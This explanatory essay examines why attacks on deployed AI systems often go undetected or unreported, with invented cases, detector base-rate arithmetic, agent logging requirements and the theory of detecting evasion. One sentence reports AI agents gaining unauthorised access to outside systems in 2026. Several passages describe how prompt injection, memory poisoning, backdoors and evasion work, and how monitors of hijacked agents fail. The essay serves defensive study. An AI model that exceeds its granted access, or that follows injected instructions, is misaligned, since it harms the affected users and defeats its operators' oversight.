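# Why attacks on deployed AI systems are rarely detected or disclosed

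## What counts as an attack on an AI system, and as an incident

Banks use machine-learning models to flag suspicious payments, security firms use them to detect malicious files, and companies let assistants built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, read mail and look up customer records. An attacker can target the model in such a system by manipulating what it reads, tampering with the data it learns from, or copying it. The field that studies these attacks is called adversarial machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) count more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted between 2021 and July 2024.

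*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how organisations should report attacks on AI agents, finds relatively few documented incidents in operational systems. Attackers may prefer easier methods, and organisations may miss attacks or notice them and not disclose them. To tell these explanations apart, readers need to know what each survey, database or law counts, because they define "AI attack" and "AI incident" quite differently.

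### The attacks

Security specialists describe damage to a system by the property the attacker breaks. Confidentiality means that only people with a right to information can access it. Integrity means that the system's data and outputs are accurate and complete. Availability means that authorised users can access the system when they need to. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the same properties, but they call confidentiality "privacy" and use that term for both secrets about the model and personal data in its training set.

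Evasion means shaping an input so that a deployed model gives the output the attacker wants. It harms integrity, although the attacker changes nothing inside the system. Researchers compute changes to an image that are too small for a person to see, but criminals often use cruder methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity-verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks by people who wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose work the NIST taxonomy summarises, examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in research.

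Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a language model reads so that it follows them instead of its user or operator. It works because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in a retrieved document can act as a command. An attacker may type the instructions to the model (direct injection) or plant them in a web page, document or email that the model will read later (indirect injection), where the victim is often the user. Depending on the instructions, the attack can compromise integrity (a false summary), confidentiality (a forwarded mailbox) or availability (a disabled search function).

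Data poisoning means tampering with a model's training data so that the model misbehaves. Indiscriminate poisoning makes the model worse for everybody, which NIST classes as harm to availability. Targeted poisoning harms integrity by changing the model's answers on a few chosen inputs. Models that keep learning after release are especially vulnerable. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter to let later malicious mail through.

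A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, usually planted by poisoning, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Gu and colleagues first demonstrated one in 2017. They added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels, and the trained classifier then put any image with that patch into the class they had picked. Backdoors mainly harm integrity. A good trigger is rare in normal use, so the model performs as its owner expects until the attacker supplies the trigger. A backdoor can also arrive in a pre-trained model offered for others to build on.

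Model extraction, usually called distillation for language models, means copying a model's behaviour by sending it queries and training another model on the answers. It harms confidentiality. The NIST definition is wider and covers any attack that extracts details of a model's architecture or parameters. According to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, queries cannot produce an exact copy, but they can produce a different model that performs about as well at the same task. Attackers often extract a model to prepare for another attack, since they can practise evasion on a good copy.

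Weight theft means copying a model's file of learned parameters, usually through an ordinary intrusion or an insider. It harms confidentiality more completely than extraction does, because the thief gets the actual model. The NIST taxonomy has no entry for weight theft because it covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. It leaves attacks on the platforms where AI runs to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. A company that loses its weights may therefore record the event as a standard data breach.

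Five invented cases put these attacks into ordinary settings:

- Case A: a fraudster shapes his payments so that they pass a bank's fraud model (evasion).
- Case B: a data supplier plants a backdoor in the records it sells, and a customer trains a model on them (data poisoning).
- Case C: a competitor copies a model through its paid interface (model extraction).
- Case D: an intruder gets into a company's network and copies the weights (weight theft).
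- Case E: an instruction hidden in an email makes a company's assistant leak customer records (prompt injection).

### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and agents that overstep

In all five cases, someone deliberately targets an AI system. In an attack made with AI, by contrast, the AI is the attacker's tool. For instance, a criminal might use a language model to write phishing emails, and the company that receives them may own no AI.

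AI agents complicate the question of what counts as an attack because they can do damage without any attacker. An agent is a system, now usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and can use tools such as a browser or a company database. It can do damage by acting beyond the authority its operator gave it, as agents at OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026 when they gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish security, which protects the AI system from malicious outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system.

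The difference between an attack and an accident is clear in principle, but it can be hard to see in a log file. The assistant in case E also exceeds its authority, and an engineer who sees only that it sent customer records to a stranger cannot tell whether it made a mistake or followed a hidden instruction. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting form for AI security incidents, with a field for whether there is evidence that someone purposely targeted the system's security. The paper's example of a "yes" is an attacker who altered a sample until it passed the check, and its example of a "no" is a user who unknowingly gave a diagnostic system a case of a disease it had never learned about. An organisation can fill in this field reliably only if it knows what happened.

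Public databases of AI incidents often combine attacks on AI with other kinds of incident. Bieringer and colleagues, whose own scheme excludes offensive uses of AI, compared nine databases in a table that runs to July 2026. Five of the nine include attacks on AI, offensive uses of AI, and ethical failures with no attacker. These five include the largest database, the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has more than 16,600 entries. A rising total in such a database is therefore not enough to show that attacks on models are rising.

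Survey results can be misread in the same way. ISACA, a professional association for people in IT audit, security and governance, polled 681 professionals in Europe in February 2026. ISACA's *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit* reports that 35% of them could not say whether their organisation had suffered an AI-powered cyberattack. Compare the Cloud's *One in three European organisations cannot confirm whether AI-powered attackers have hit* (2026) adds that the question covered the previous twelve months. The question was about attacks made with AI, so the figure does not show that a third of organisations cannot tell whether anyone has attacked their models. The accompanying results concern phishing and social engineering, which 71% of respondents found harder to spot than before.

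Some of the 35% who answered "don't know" may have detected an attack without knowing what tools the attacker used. A security team can know that a phishing email arrived and what it did, but not whether a person or a language model wrote it. The respondents were also individuals, some of them in audit or privacy roles, so their organisations may have known things they did not. An equivalent question about attacks on AI would ask whether anyone had evaded, poisoned or copied the organisation's own models, or injected prompts into them. A bank in the position of case A could truthfully answer "no" to ISACA's question and "yes" to that one.

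### Vulnerability, incident, near miss

Following the security standard ISO/IEC 27000, Pustozerova and colleagues define an attack as an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to access or use it without authorization. A failed attempt still counts, so the fraudster in case A has carried out an attack even if the bank stops his payments.

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has. Bieringer and colleagues record vulnerabilities and incidents separately, because one vulnerability can lead to many incidents and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities. Much of what circulates as evidence of AI attacks describes vulnerabilities rather than incidents. ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, includes evasions of malware and email filters from Palo Alto Networks, Cylance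 and Proofpoint. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers carried out all of these as demonstrations, and none resulted in an attack in the wild.

For the OECD, an AI incident is an event involving an AI system in which harm occurred. An event that could have caused harm but did not is a near miss. Bieringer and colleagues build on the OECD's wording and define an AI security incident by two conditions, both of which must hold. The event must affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. It must also lead to at least one of four harms:

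- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The definition matters in practice because ETSI, a European standards body, has taken the scheme as the basis for a reporting standard.

Cases A and E pass the test easily. The bank loses money, which most people would count as property, and the leaked records involve the customers' legal right to privacy. Case B does not pass at first. Once the customer trains its model on the supplier's records, the system's integrity is compromised, but nobody has used the trigger or been harmed, so under the definition there is only a vulnerability and not yet an incident. An incident begins when someone supplies the trigger and harm follows, which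 may happen a year later or never. If the customer finds and removes the backdoor in time, the event is a near miss, even though the supplier deliberately sabotaged what it sold.

The copied models are harder to classify. Case D may qualify as an incident under the definition's intellectual property clause, because if the law protects the weights, for example as a trade secret, taking them is a breach even without further damage. In case C, the competitor paid for every query and received only the answers that any customer would receive. It may have broken the terms of service, but whether that also infringes an intellectual property right is a legal question that the model's owner may never have examined. Copying a model might also count as harm to property. The reporting form that accompanies the definition lists financial loss and effects on intangible property among the possible harms,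 which would seem to cover lost sales. However, lost sales appear late and have many possible causes.

A reasonable argument for the harm condition is that systems on the open internet attract constant probing, so a register of every attempt would be useless. But harm is also the part of the definition people find hardest to apply. When three of the taxonomy's authors independently tagged the same five incidents, their tags overlapped well (a mean of 0.71 on the Jaccard index, which runs from 0 for no shared tags to 1 for identical sets). They disagreed most about harm, where two had much less background than the third.

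A broader definition works better for studying what organisations fail to notice. Under this definition, an AI security incident is any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, whether or not harm has followed. Cases B, C and D are then incidents from the first day. People often notice an attack because of the harm it causes, so a definition that requires harm excludes many of the attacks that go unnoticed.

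### From attack to public record

An attack becomes public knowledge through a series of steps, and a case can drop out at each of them.

1. The attack leaves a trace. Case C leaves a trail of queries only if the company stores them, and the assistant in case E may keep no copy of the email it read. Traces also expire. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the six-month minimum for keeping logs under the EU's AI Act may run out before anyone recognises an attack that someone planted bit by bit.
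2. Someone notices. In case B there is nothing odd to see until the trigger appears, and then perhaps one strange output among thousands.
3. Someone recognises malice. Every fraud model misses some fraud, so an analyst who finds the payments in case A may see an ordinary error. The competitor in case C looks like a good customer.
4. Someone records the event as an attack on AI. An engineer may adjust the assistant in case E and close the ticket as a model error. The security team in case D may log a network breach and not mention that one of the stolen files was a model.
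5. The organisation reports the event to someone outside, such as a regulator or a group of companies that exchange security information.
6. Someone publishes it. A regulator or a sharing group may keep the report confidential.

Detection comprises steps 2 and 3, noticing an event and recognising it as an attack. Disclosure comprises steps 5 and 6 and may be confidential or public. If *p*₁ is the probability that an attack leaves a trace, *p*₂ the probability that someone notices it given that there is a trace, and so on, then the share of attacks that reach the public record along this path is

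*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆.

Moderate losses at each step compound quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that seven in ten cases survive each step. About 12 of 100 attacks would then become public. A law that forced organisations to report every attack they had recorded would set *p*₅ to 1 and raise the total to about 17. The other 83 would remain unknown to the public, most of them because nobody had detected or recorded them.

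Sometimes an organisation learns of an attack at the same time as the public, because a customer finds his own data online or a researcher discovers a backdoor and writes it up. Most of the databases that Bieringer and colleagues compared rely on media articles rather than reports from the affected organisations, which favours attacks whose effects outsiders can see. Leaked customer records, as in case E, have a fair chance of reaching a journalist, while copied weights may sit on the intruder's own servers for years.

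## Why security monitoring misses attacks on models

A company's security team seldom watches a model directly, but instead watches the computers, accounts and networks around it, with methods that go back more than forty years. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) traces intrusion detection to a 1980 report by James P. Anderson. To catch people using somebody else's account, Anderson proposed searching a computer's records for activity at odd hours, unusually frequent use, large volumes of data read, and abnormal patterns of access to programs or data. Later systems followed two strategies. Anomaly detection treats whatever is unusual for a given user or machine as suspect. Policy detection, as Axelsson calls it, applies rules written in advance about which behaviour to forbid.

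*Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) describes how security monitoring works in a modern company. Each computer logs security events, such as the start of a new program, and forwards them to a security information and event management system (SIEM), where analysts search the logs and run detection rules. Typical rules flag files that match known malware, connections to addresses that attackers have used before, logins from unlikely places, and unexpected changes to accounts or settings. These are signs that somebody has broken in or that software is running where it should not.

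An attack on a model may involve neither a suspicious login nor malware. In case A, the fraudster submits a payment through the bank's ordinary payment page, from a valid account. The server passes it to the fraud model, which returns a score, as it does for every other payment. No new program starts and no file changes. Only the content of the payment is wrong, so a SIEM rule about logins or malware would not detect it.

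Most of the other cases look just as normal. The poisoned records in case B arrive from an approved supplier through an approved channel. The competitor in case C has a paid account, and its heavy use might trigger a volume alert, but so might any large customer's. The email in case E needs no infected attachment, because the attack is a sentence in the email itself. The assistant then sends out the customer records with its own valid credentials, using a mail tool that the company gave it. A filter that checks outgoing mail for customer data might catch the leak, but it would not show why the assistant sent the records. Only case D, where an intruder moves through the network and copies a large file, is the kind of event that ordinary monitoring is designed to catch.

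*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) lists checking inputs before they reach the model among the basic safeguards that are hard to apply to machine learning. A programmer can write a rule that rejects a date of birth that is not a date. But companies usually train a model because nobody could write rules that separate good inputs from bad ones, so there is no similar rule for rejecting a fraudulent payment that looks legitimate.

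### Telling an attack from an ordinary error

If an analyst does check the model's outputs and finds a wrong one, it could be an ordinary error or the result of an attack. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) separates the two with a simple calculation. Let *A* be the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs and *p* the share of inputs that are hostile, and assume that every attack succeeds. Ordinary errors make up (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) of all predictions, and attacks make up *p*.

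In their example, the model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are hostile. Out of 10,000 predictions, 495 are ordinary errors and 100 are successful attacks, so about one error in six is an attack. If only 10 inputs in 1,000,000 are hostile, there are about 50,000 ordinary errors and 10 attacks, so about one error in 5,000 is an attack. An engineer who examined 100 errors a day would see an attack about once every 50 days and would still have to recognise it.

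This assumes that the engineer knows which outputs are wrong. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when a customer disputes it weeks later, and a lender never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. Evasion makes wrong outputs even harder to identify. Banks send the payments that their model flags to human reviewers, so a fraudster who fools the model also avoids the people most likely to notice the fraud.

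Many teams wait for complaints. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people who build or supply data for machine-learning models. Some relied on clients or users to report errors. Others tracked accuracy, and one participant's team periodically used statistics to compare current data with data from a month earlier. Mink and colleagues think such checks could reveal attacks that visibly damage a model or involve many repeated queries. But the checks could miss subtle evasion, and they would detect an attack only after it had done damage.

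More basically, comparing new data with old shows that the data has changed but not why. Data also changes when customers change their habits, a company enters a new market or a supplier switches software. Engineers call this drift, and it can look very much like tampering. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured something similar in detectors that use the record of an AI agent's tool calls to detect whether an attacker has hijacked it. They hid the tools' names during testing, so that the detectors faced tools they had never seen in training. The share of harmless sessions wrongly flagged rose from 19% to 66% for one detector and from 4.5% to 74% for another. A company that gave its agent a new set of tools could therefore get many false alerts. Hiding some of the names at random during training as well partly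 fixed the problem, keeping the second detector's false alarm rate between 5% and 7%.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

When attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 inputs a day, of which 10 are hostile, and a detector catches 99% of hostile inputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day, it catches 9.9 of the 10 attacks but also flags about 1,000 harmless inputs. An analyst who opens an alert has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of finding an attack, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of inputs correctly.

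The mistake of expecting most alerts to be real is an example of the base-rate fallacy. The base rate is the share of all events that are attacks, here 1 in 100,000. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of attacks that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags, then Bayes' theorem gives the share of alerts that are real:

real alerts / all alerts = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

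The next table keeps *b* and *d* fixed and varies the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | True alarms per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.9 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.9 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 9.9 | 9 in 10 |

If a detector catches nearly every attack and its false-alarm rate equals the base rate of attacks, about half of its alerts are real. Reducing false alarms can raise that share much more than catching more attacks does. Suppose 10 of every million inputs are attacks. A detector that caught all 10 but wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless inputs would be right in only about one of every 100 alerts. A detector that caught only 5 but wrongly flagged 0.001% of harmless inputs would be right in about one of every three.

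Whether a detector is usable depends on how many alerts the company can investigate. If each alert takes ten minutes, a detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate creates about 168 hours of work a day, enough for 21 full-time analysts. At 0.01%, the work falls to about 18 hours, which two or three people could handle if they accepted that ten of every eleven alerts would be false. In this example, the detector becomes usable at a false-alarm rate between 0.01% and 0.001%, which is 10 to 100 times lower than the original rate.

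Axelsson made this argument about ordinary intrusion detection in 1999. He imagined a small installation that produced 1,000,000 log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each leaving ten records. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that never missed an intrusion would be right in 66% of its alerts, and one that caught 70% of intrusions would be right in 58%. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, even the perfect detector would be right in only about 2% of its alerts. Axelsson thought the person on duty would soon learn to ignore the alarm. He mentions old advice that the best time to get round a burglar alarm is during the working day, when the guards are used to false alarms.

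These results depend on the base rate, which nobody knows for attacks on most models. If 10,000 of the million daily inputs were hostile, the original detector would raise 9,900 true alarms and 990 false ones, so 91% of its alarms would be real. The same detector can therefore be useful to a service under constant attack and nearly useless to a company attacked ten times a day.

Tests of detectors tend to hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents. In the test sets that mixed normal and abnormal cases, 16% to 86% of the samples were attacks or other anomalies. They then calculated how their own detectors would do if attacks were rarer. Given one hijacked session and one harmless one, one of these detectors scored the hijacked session higher 88% of the time, a respectable result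 on a standard measure. But if 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, only one alert in 250 would be real, and 0.1% is still 100 times the base rate in the worked example.

The researchers also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that uses a language model to check whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user never set. At a 2% attack rate, between 5% and 32% of its alerts would be real, depending on the benchmark and the language model used. One detector raised no false alarms in the first benchmark, but it had apparently learned to recognise the templates used to generate the data. Most of the evidence comes from simple detectors and artificial sessions, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a real company, but the effect of the base rate will carry over because it follows from the formula.

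Detectors that screen text for injected instructions face the same trade-off. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that PromptGuard, a popular lightweight detector, caught 22.8% of attacks in its tests while wrongly flagging about 3% of harmless inputs, which the paper considers too many for practical use. With a stricter threshold, false alarms fell to 1% and detection to 12.8%. In the worked example, the stricter threshold would produce 10,000 false alarms a day and catch between one and two attacks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) likewise treats performance at low false-alarm rates as the measure that matters for a system that screens every tool output, because nearly all outputs are harmless.

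Adding a second detector may not remove many false alarms, because detectors often make mistakes on the same inputs. If the second had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent, alerting only when both flagged an input would reduce the 1,000 daily false alarms to one and still catch 9.8 of the attacks. But *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that detectors gave near-certain injection scores to harmless text that used security vocabulary but contained no instruction to override anything. A second detector trained on similar examples would probably flag much of that text too. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on what a company's users write about. Abbasi and colleagues found that, at a 2% attack rate, 11.7% of one detector's alerts would be real if all the harmless sessions were ordinary ones, but only 3.9% if they were all designed to be hard to tell from attacks.

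A company learns very little from the absence of alarms. If 10 of 1,000,000 inputs were attacks, a broken detector that never raised an alarm would still classify 99.999% of inputs correctly. To find out how many attacks its detector misses, the company would need to test it on a set of confirmed attacks, which few companies have.

### Who watches the model

In 2020, few organisations were equipped to monitor their models for attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each they spoke to the developer who led model building and the person responsible for securing the organisation's infrastructure, sometimes the same person. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 out of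 28.) Only five said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, who worried mainly about phishing and malware, said that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

The interviews also showed why models were missing from the SIEM. Siva Kumar and colleagues called machine-learning environments "illegible" to security analysts, who could not see what went on inside them. The researchers proposed that developers identify the important activities in their system, carry out the attacks they fear most, check that each attack leaves a trace in the logs, and send those logs to the SIEM. The sample contained no startups and leaned heavily towards cybersecurity, health care and other fields that take security seriously, so the average company was probably no better prepared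 than those interviewed.

Interviews by Mink and colleagues help explain why the gap persisted. The researchers recruited participants through the freelancing platform Upwork and did not mention security in the advertisement, to avoid attracting people with a special interest in it. Nearly half of the 21 participants had never heard of adversarial machine learning. None reported monitoring their models for attacks, and only one, a defence contractor, had a dedicated team for the problem. When asked who was responsible for securing a model, participants named the security programmer, the web developers, the IT department or the owner of the company.

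Some of them also misunderstood how the attacks work. One participant, whose company offered models through a public interface, believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems to craft a misleading input, when sending queries through that interface is enough. Another, who worked on financial models, regarded the security team as the first line of defence, but described it as relatively isolated and had never worked on a project with it. In the 2020 interviews, many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning toolkits were secure because large companies had published them.

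Separation between teams makes poisoning especially hard to detect. The attacker tampers with data while one team is collecting it, a second team trains the model, and the effect shows up in a product that a third team runs. Several of Mink and colleagues' participants did not know how other teams gathered or used the data, and some considered data safe simply because it came from inside the company or from a client.

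Buying a model as a service further splits the evidence between customer and provider. Ten of the 28 organisations in the 2020 study did this, and one respondent expected the provider to take care of robustness. A customer can record the prompts it sends and the answers it receives. The provider may also hold records of suspicious activity across its other customers, which the customer cannot see. But the provider cannot tell from its own logs that a payment the model approved turned out to be fraudulent. If an employee connects a work mailbox to an assistant the company never approved, the security team may have no record of the assistant's activity.

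These interview studies are small, and both predate the spread of AI agents. Companies may have assigned clearer responsibility since then. The technical problem remains, however, and a 2026 paper by Pustozerova and colleagues still lists the automatic detection of security incidents in agents as an open research question.

Raff and colleagues give a reason why companies might sensibly leave their models undefended. Robust models, which engineers train to resist manipulated inputs, cost more to train and usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Suppose an ordinary error and a successful attack cost the same. Ignoring the extra training cost, a robust model then at least breaks even if it loses no more than *A* × *p* in accuracy, where *A* is the undefended model's accuracy and *p* is the share of inputs that are hostile. For the model with 95% accuracy and 1% hostile inputs, that limit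 is just under one percentage point. At 10 hostile inputs in a million, it is about a thousandth of a percentage point, and hardly any robust model could keep its loss that small. Raff and colleagues accept that the answer changes when attacks cost far more than ordinary errors. For instance, an honest customer may return a loan approved by mistake, while a criminal may already have moved the money abroad.

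This seems right for a company that actually faces few attacks, and similar reasoning could justify spending little on monitoring. But the calculation requires a value for *p*, and a company that does not monitor its models has little basis for choosing one.

### What an investigator needs from an agent's logs

With a simple classifier, an investigator may need only the input, the output and the version of the model. With an AI agent, the cause of an incident may lie many steps back. Pustozerova and colleagues list the records that would let someone reconstruct it:

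- The context, meaning all the text available to the model at each step, including messages, retrieved documents and the model's own reasoning.
- Every read from and write to the agent's memory, with the origin of any outside data.
- Every tool call, with the arguments the agent passed and the response it got.
- The chain of delegation, showing which person or agent started the task, who passed it on, and whose permissions the agent was using.

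In case E, the tool log would show that the assistant sent customer records to an outside address, and the context would show the hidden instruction that caused it. The delegation record would show whether the assistant acted for an employee who was allowed to see those records or under its own account with overly broad access. Pustozerova and colleagues also want companies to log both what the agent's design allowed and what the agent did, since an agent may have access to twenty tools and use two.

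More logging does not always make an incident easier to understand. A log may record where on a web page an agent clicked, when the investigator needs to know that it pressed the "approve" button. Agents that work together may run on machines whose clocks are not synchronized, which makes the order of events hard to establish. A compromised agent might also alter its own logs. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore recommend storing the logged context so that any change to it can be detected, though doing this efficiently is still a research problem.

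Full records are also expensive and intrusive. An agent may reread much of what came before at each step, so a log that saves the whole context every time stores the same text repeatedly. For an assistant that reads mail, that text includes private correspondence, often from people who have never dealt with the company that runs the assistant. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect and keep only the personal data they need. The recommended records also include the authentication tokens that agents use to access other systems, so a badly protected log could become a target for thieves.

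The EU's AI Act sets minimum logging requirements for high-risk systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring and credit. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) require logging throughout a system's lifetime and keeping the logs for at least six months. The articles do not specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation, so a company might comply and still lack the records needed to explain case E. Recent amendments have postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I.

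Keeping logs for six months may also not be enough. Suppose that in January an attacker emails a company's assistant and gets it to save a false note in its memory that a supplier has a new bank account. Nothing happens until September, when the supplier sends a large invoice and the assistant directs the payment to the attacker. If the company deletes its logs after six months, investigators will find the note but not the email that put it there.

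The Act allows companies to keep logs for longer, which Pustozerova and colleagues suggest may be in the companies' own interest. Data protection law favors deleting logs sooner, particularly full transcripts. As a compromise, companies could delete the transcripts on schedule but keep a short record of each memory write, with its date and source, for several years. In September, that record would at least show that the false bank details came from an outside email received in January.

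## Detecting evasion and prompt injection

In case A, the fraudster has a stolen card and a rough idea of what the bank's fraud model flags. He keeps the amounts modest, picks shops the cardholder might use, and pays at ordinary times of day. If the bank blocks payments with a fraud score above 0.8 and the model gives his a score of 0.1, the payment goes through. The bank has no second system to check whether someone shaped the payment to get that score, so it receives no alert.

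Three weeks later, the cardholder finds the payment on a statement and disputes it. The bank takes the money back from the shop (a chargeback) and records the payment as missed fraud, the same label it gives to payments by thieves who knew nothing about the model and got lucky. If the bank later retrains the model on recent chargebacks, the new version may well stop payments like this one, but the bank would have fixed the weakness without learning that anyone had deliberately exploited it.

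### Ways to detect evasion

Some detectors look for manipulation by testing whether an input is statistically unusual. For example, a detector can learn what ordinary payments look like and flag any that don't fit the pattern. This assumes that manipulated inputs differ from ordinary ones in something the detector measures. A fraudster who knows about the detector can try to make a payment that gets a low fraud score and also looks ordinary. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed all ten detectors they examined. Many failed even when the attacker did not know which defence was in use. Researchers had believed that certain properties gave manipulated images away, but Carlini and Wagner found that an attacker could make manipulated images without those properties.

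The bank could also run several models and investigate the payments on which they disagree. This works if an input that fools one model does not fool the others, but models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, as injection detectors do. An attacker who expects several models may still be able to find a payment that gets past all of them, though this takes more effort. The models will also disagree about many borderline honest payments.

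A third approach is to watch the sequence of queries. Someone searching for a weak point may send many slightly different inputs and note which ones succeed, so a company can look for runs of similar inputs from one source. This assumes that the attacker needs many attempts and that the company can link them. The attacker may spread the attempts over many accounts and several weeks, or practise on a copy of the model and send the company only the finished input.

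Some attackers need few attempts. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2023) examines a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-place team used 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. The operator of a service that handles a million inputs a day would struggle to notice 320 queries spread over a few accounts.

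Companies can make probing less useful by giving attackers less feedback. Facebook's spam filter, which Apruzzese and colleagues also describe, has four layers, the first of which aim to block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries. Few events therefore reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The filter combines results from several layers and does not respond immediately, so a spammer may not know which attempt failed or why. A bank has less freedom to delay because a customer at a till needs an answer within seconds.

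### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that a robust detector of manipulated inputs can be turned into a robust classifier, although the classifier withstands changes only half as large as the detector does and may need an impractical amount of computation. Detection still looks easier than correct classification because, for example, a bank that suspects manipulation can send the payment to a reviewer without first working out whether it is fraudulent.

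The theorem concerns attackers who can change an input only up to a certain distance, and it holds for any distance metric. For payments, the distance could be the number of fields, such as the amount, time or shop, that a fraudster changes to evade the model. A detector that is robust at a distance of four fields classifies the unaltered payment correctly and, if the fraudster changes up to four fields, either still gives the right label or rejects the payment as suspicious.

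Tramèr's method turns this detector into a classifier that is robust at a distance of two fields and always gives a label:

1. Run the detector on the payment. If the detector does not reject it, use the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all payments that differ from it in at most two fields for one that the detector accepts. Use the label of that payment.

Suppose the fraudster changes two fields and the detector rejects the result. The search will find a payment the detector accepts, because the original payment is only two fields away and the detector accepts it. If the search finds a different payment first, that payment is at most two fields from the altered one, and so at most four from the original. Within that distance, the detector correctly labels every payment it accepts, so the classifier is correct whichever payment the search finds.

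The search makes this classifier impractical. If a payment had 30 fields with 100 possible values each, the bank would have to check about 4.3 million payments before it could decide on one. For a neural network that classifies images, the search is generally intractable. The theorem allows the classifier unlimited computation for each decision. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr cites evidence that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does.

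The proof also works in the other direction. A classifier that is robust to changes in two fields can be turned into a detector that is robust to changes in four, again with a search that takes a lot of computation. The detector checks every payment that differs from the one it received in at most two fields, and rejects the received payment if the classifier gives any of them a different label.

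Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known. One detector's results implied a classifier at least 75% accurate against attacks on which the best existing classifier was 30% accurate. None of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. More likely, the tests were too weak, since most used fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector. Other researchers later broke many of these detectors with stronger attacks.

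The theorem leaves open whether robust detection is possible. People can recognise slightly altered images, which suggests that robust classification is possible, and if it is, so is robust detection. The theorem also does not rule out that unlimited computation makes robust classification much easier, in which case a strong detector would be less surprising. Finally, the theorem covers only detectors that must withstand every attack within a given distance. A bank could still benefit from a detector that stops only crude attacks if most of its attackers are crude.

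### Evasion of a working phishing detector

The best evidence on how crude real attackers' methods are comes from a commercial phishing detector. Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, and found no real incident caused by the kind of manipulated input that researchers study. They then asked a cybersecurity company for data from its detector, which uses deep learning to find phishing websites.

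*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a phishing detector that compares the appearance of a web page with the genuine pages of well-known brands. The detector gives close imitations a high score and treats them as phishing, and it gives pages that look nothing like any of the brands a low score and treats them as harmless. Pages with scores in between go into a queue for human analysts, and the company uses the results to improve the detector.

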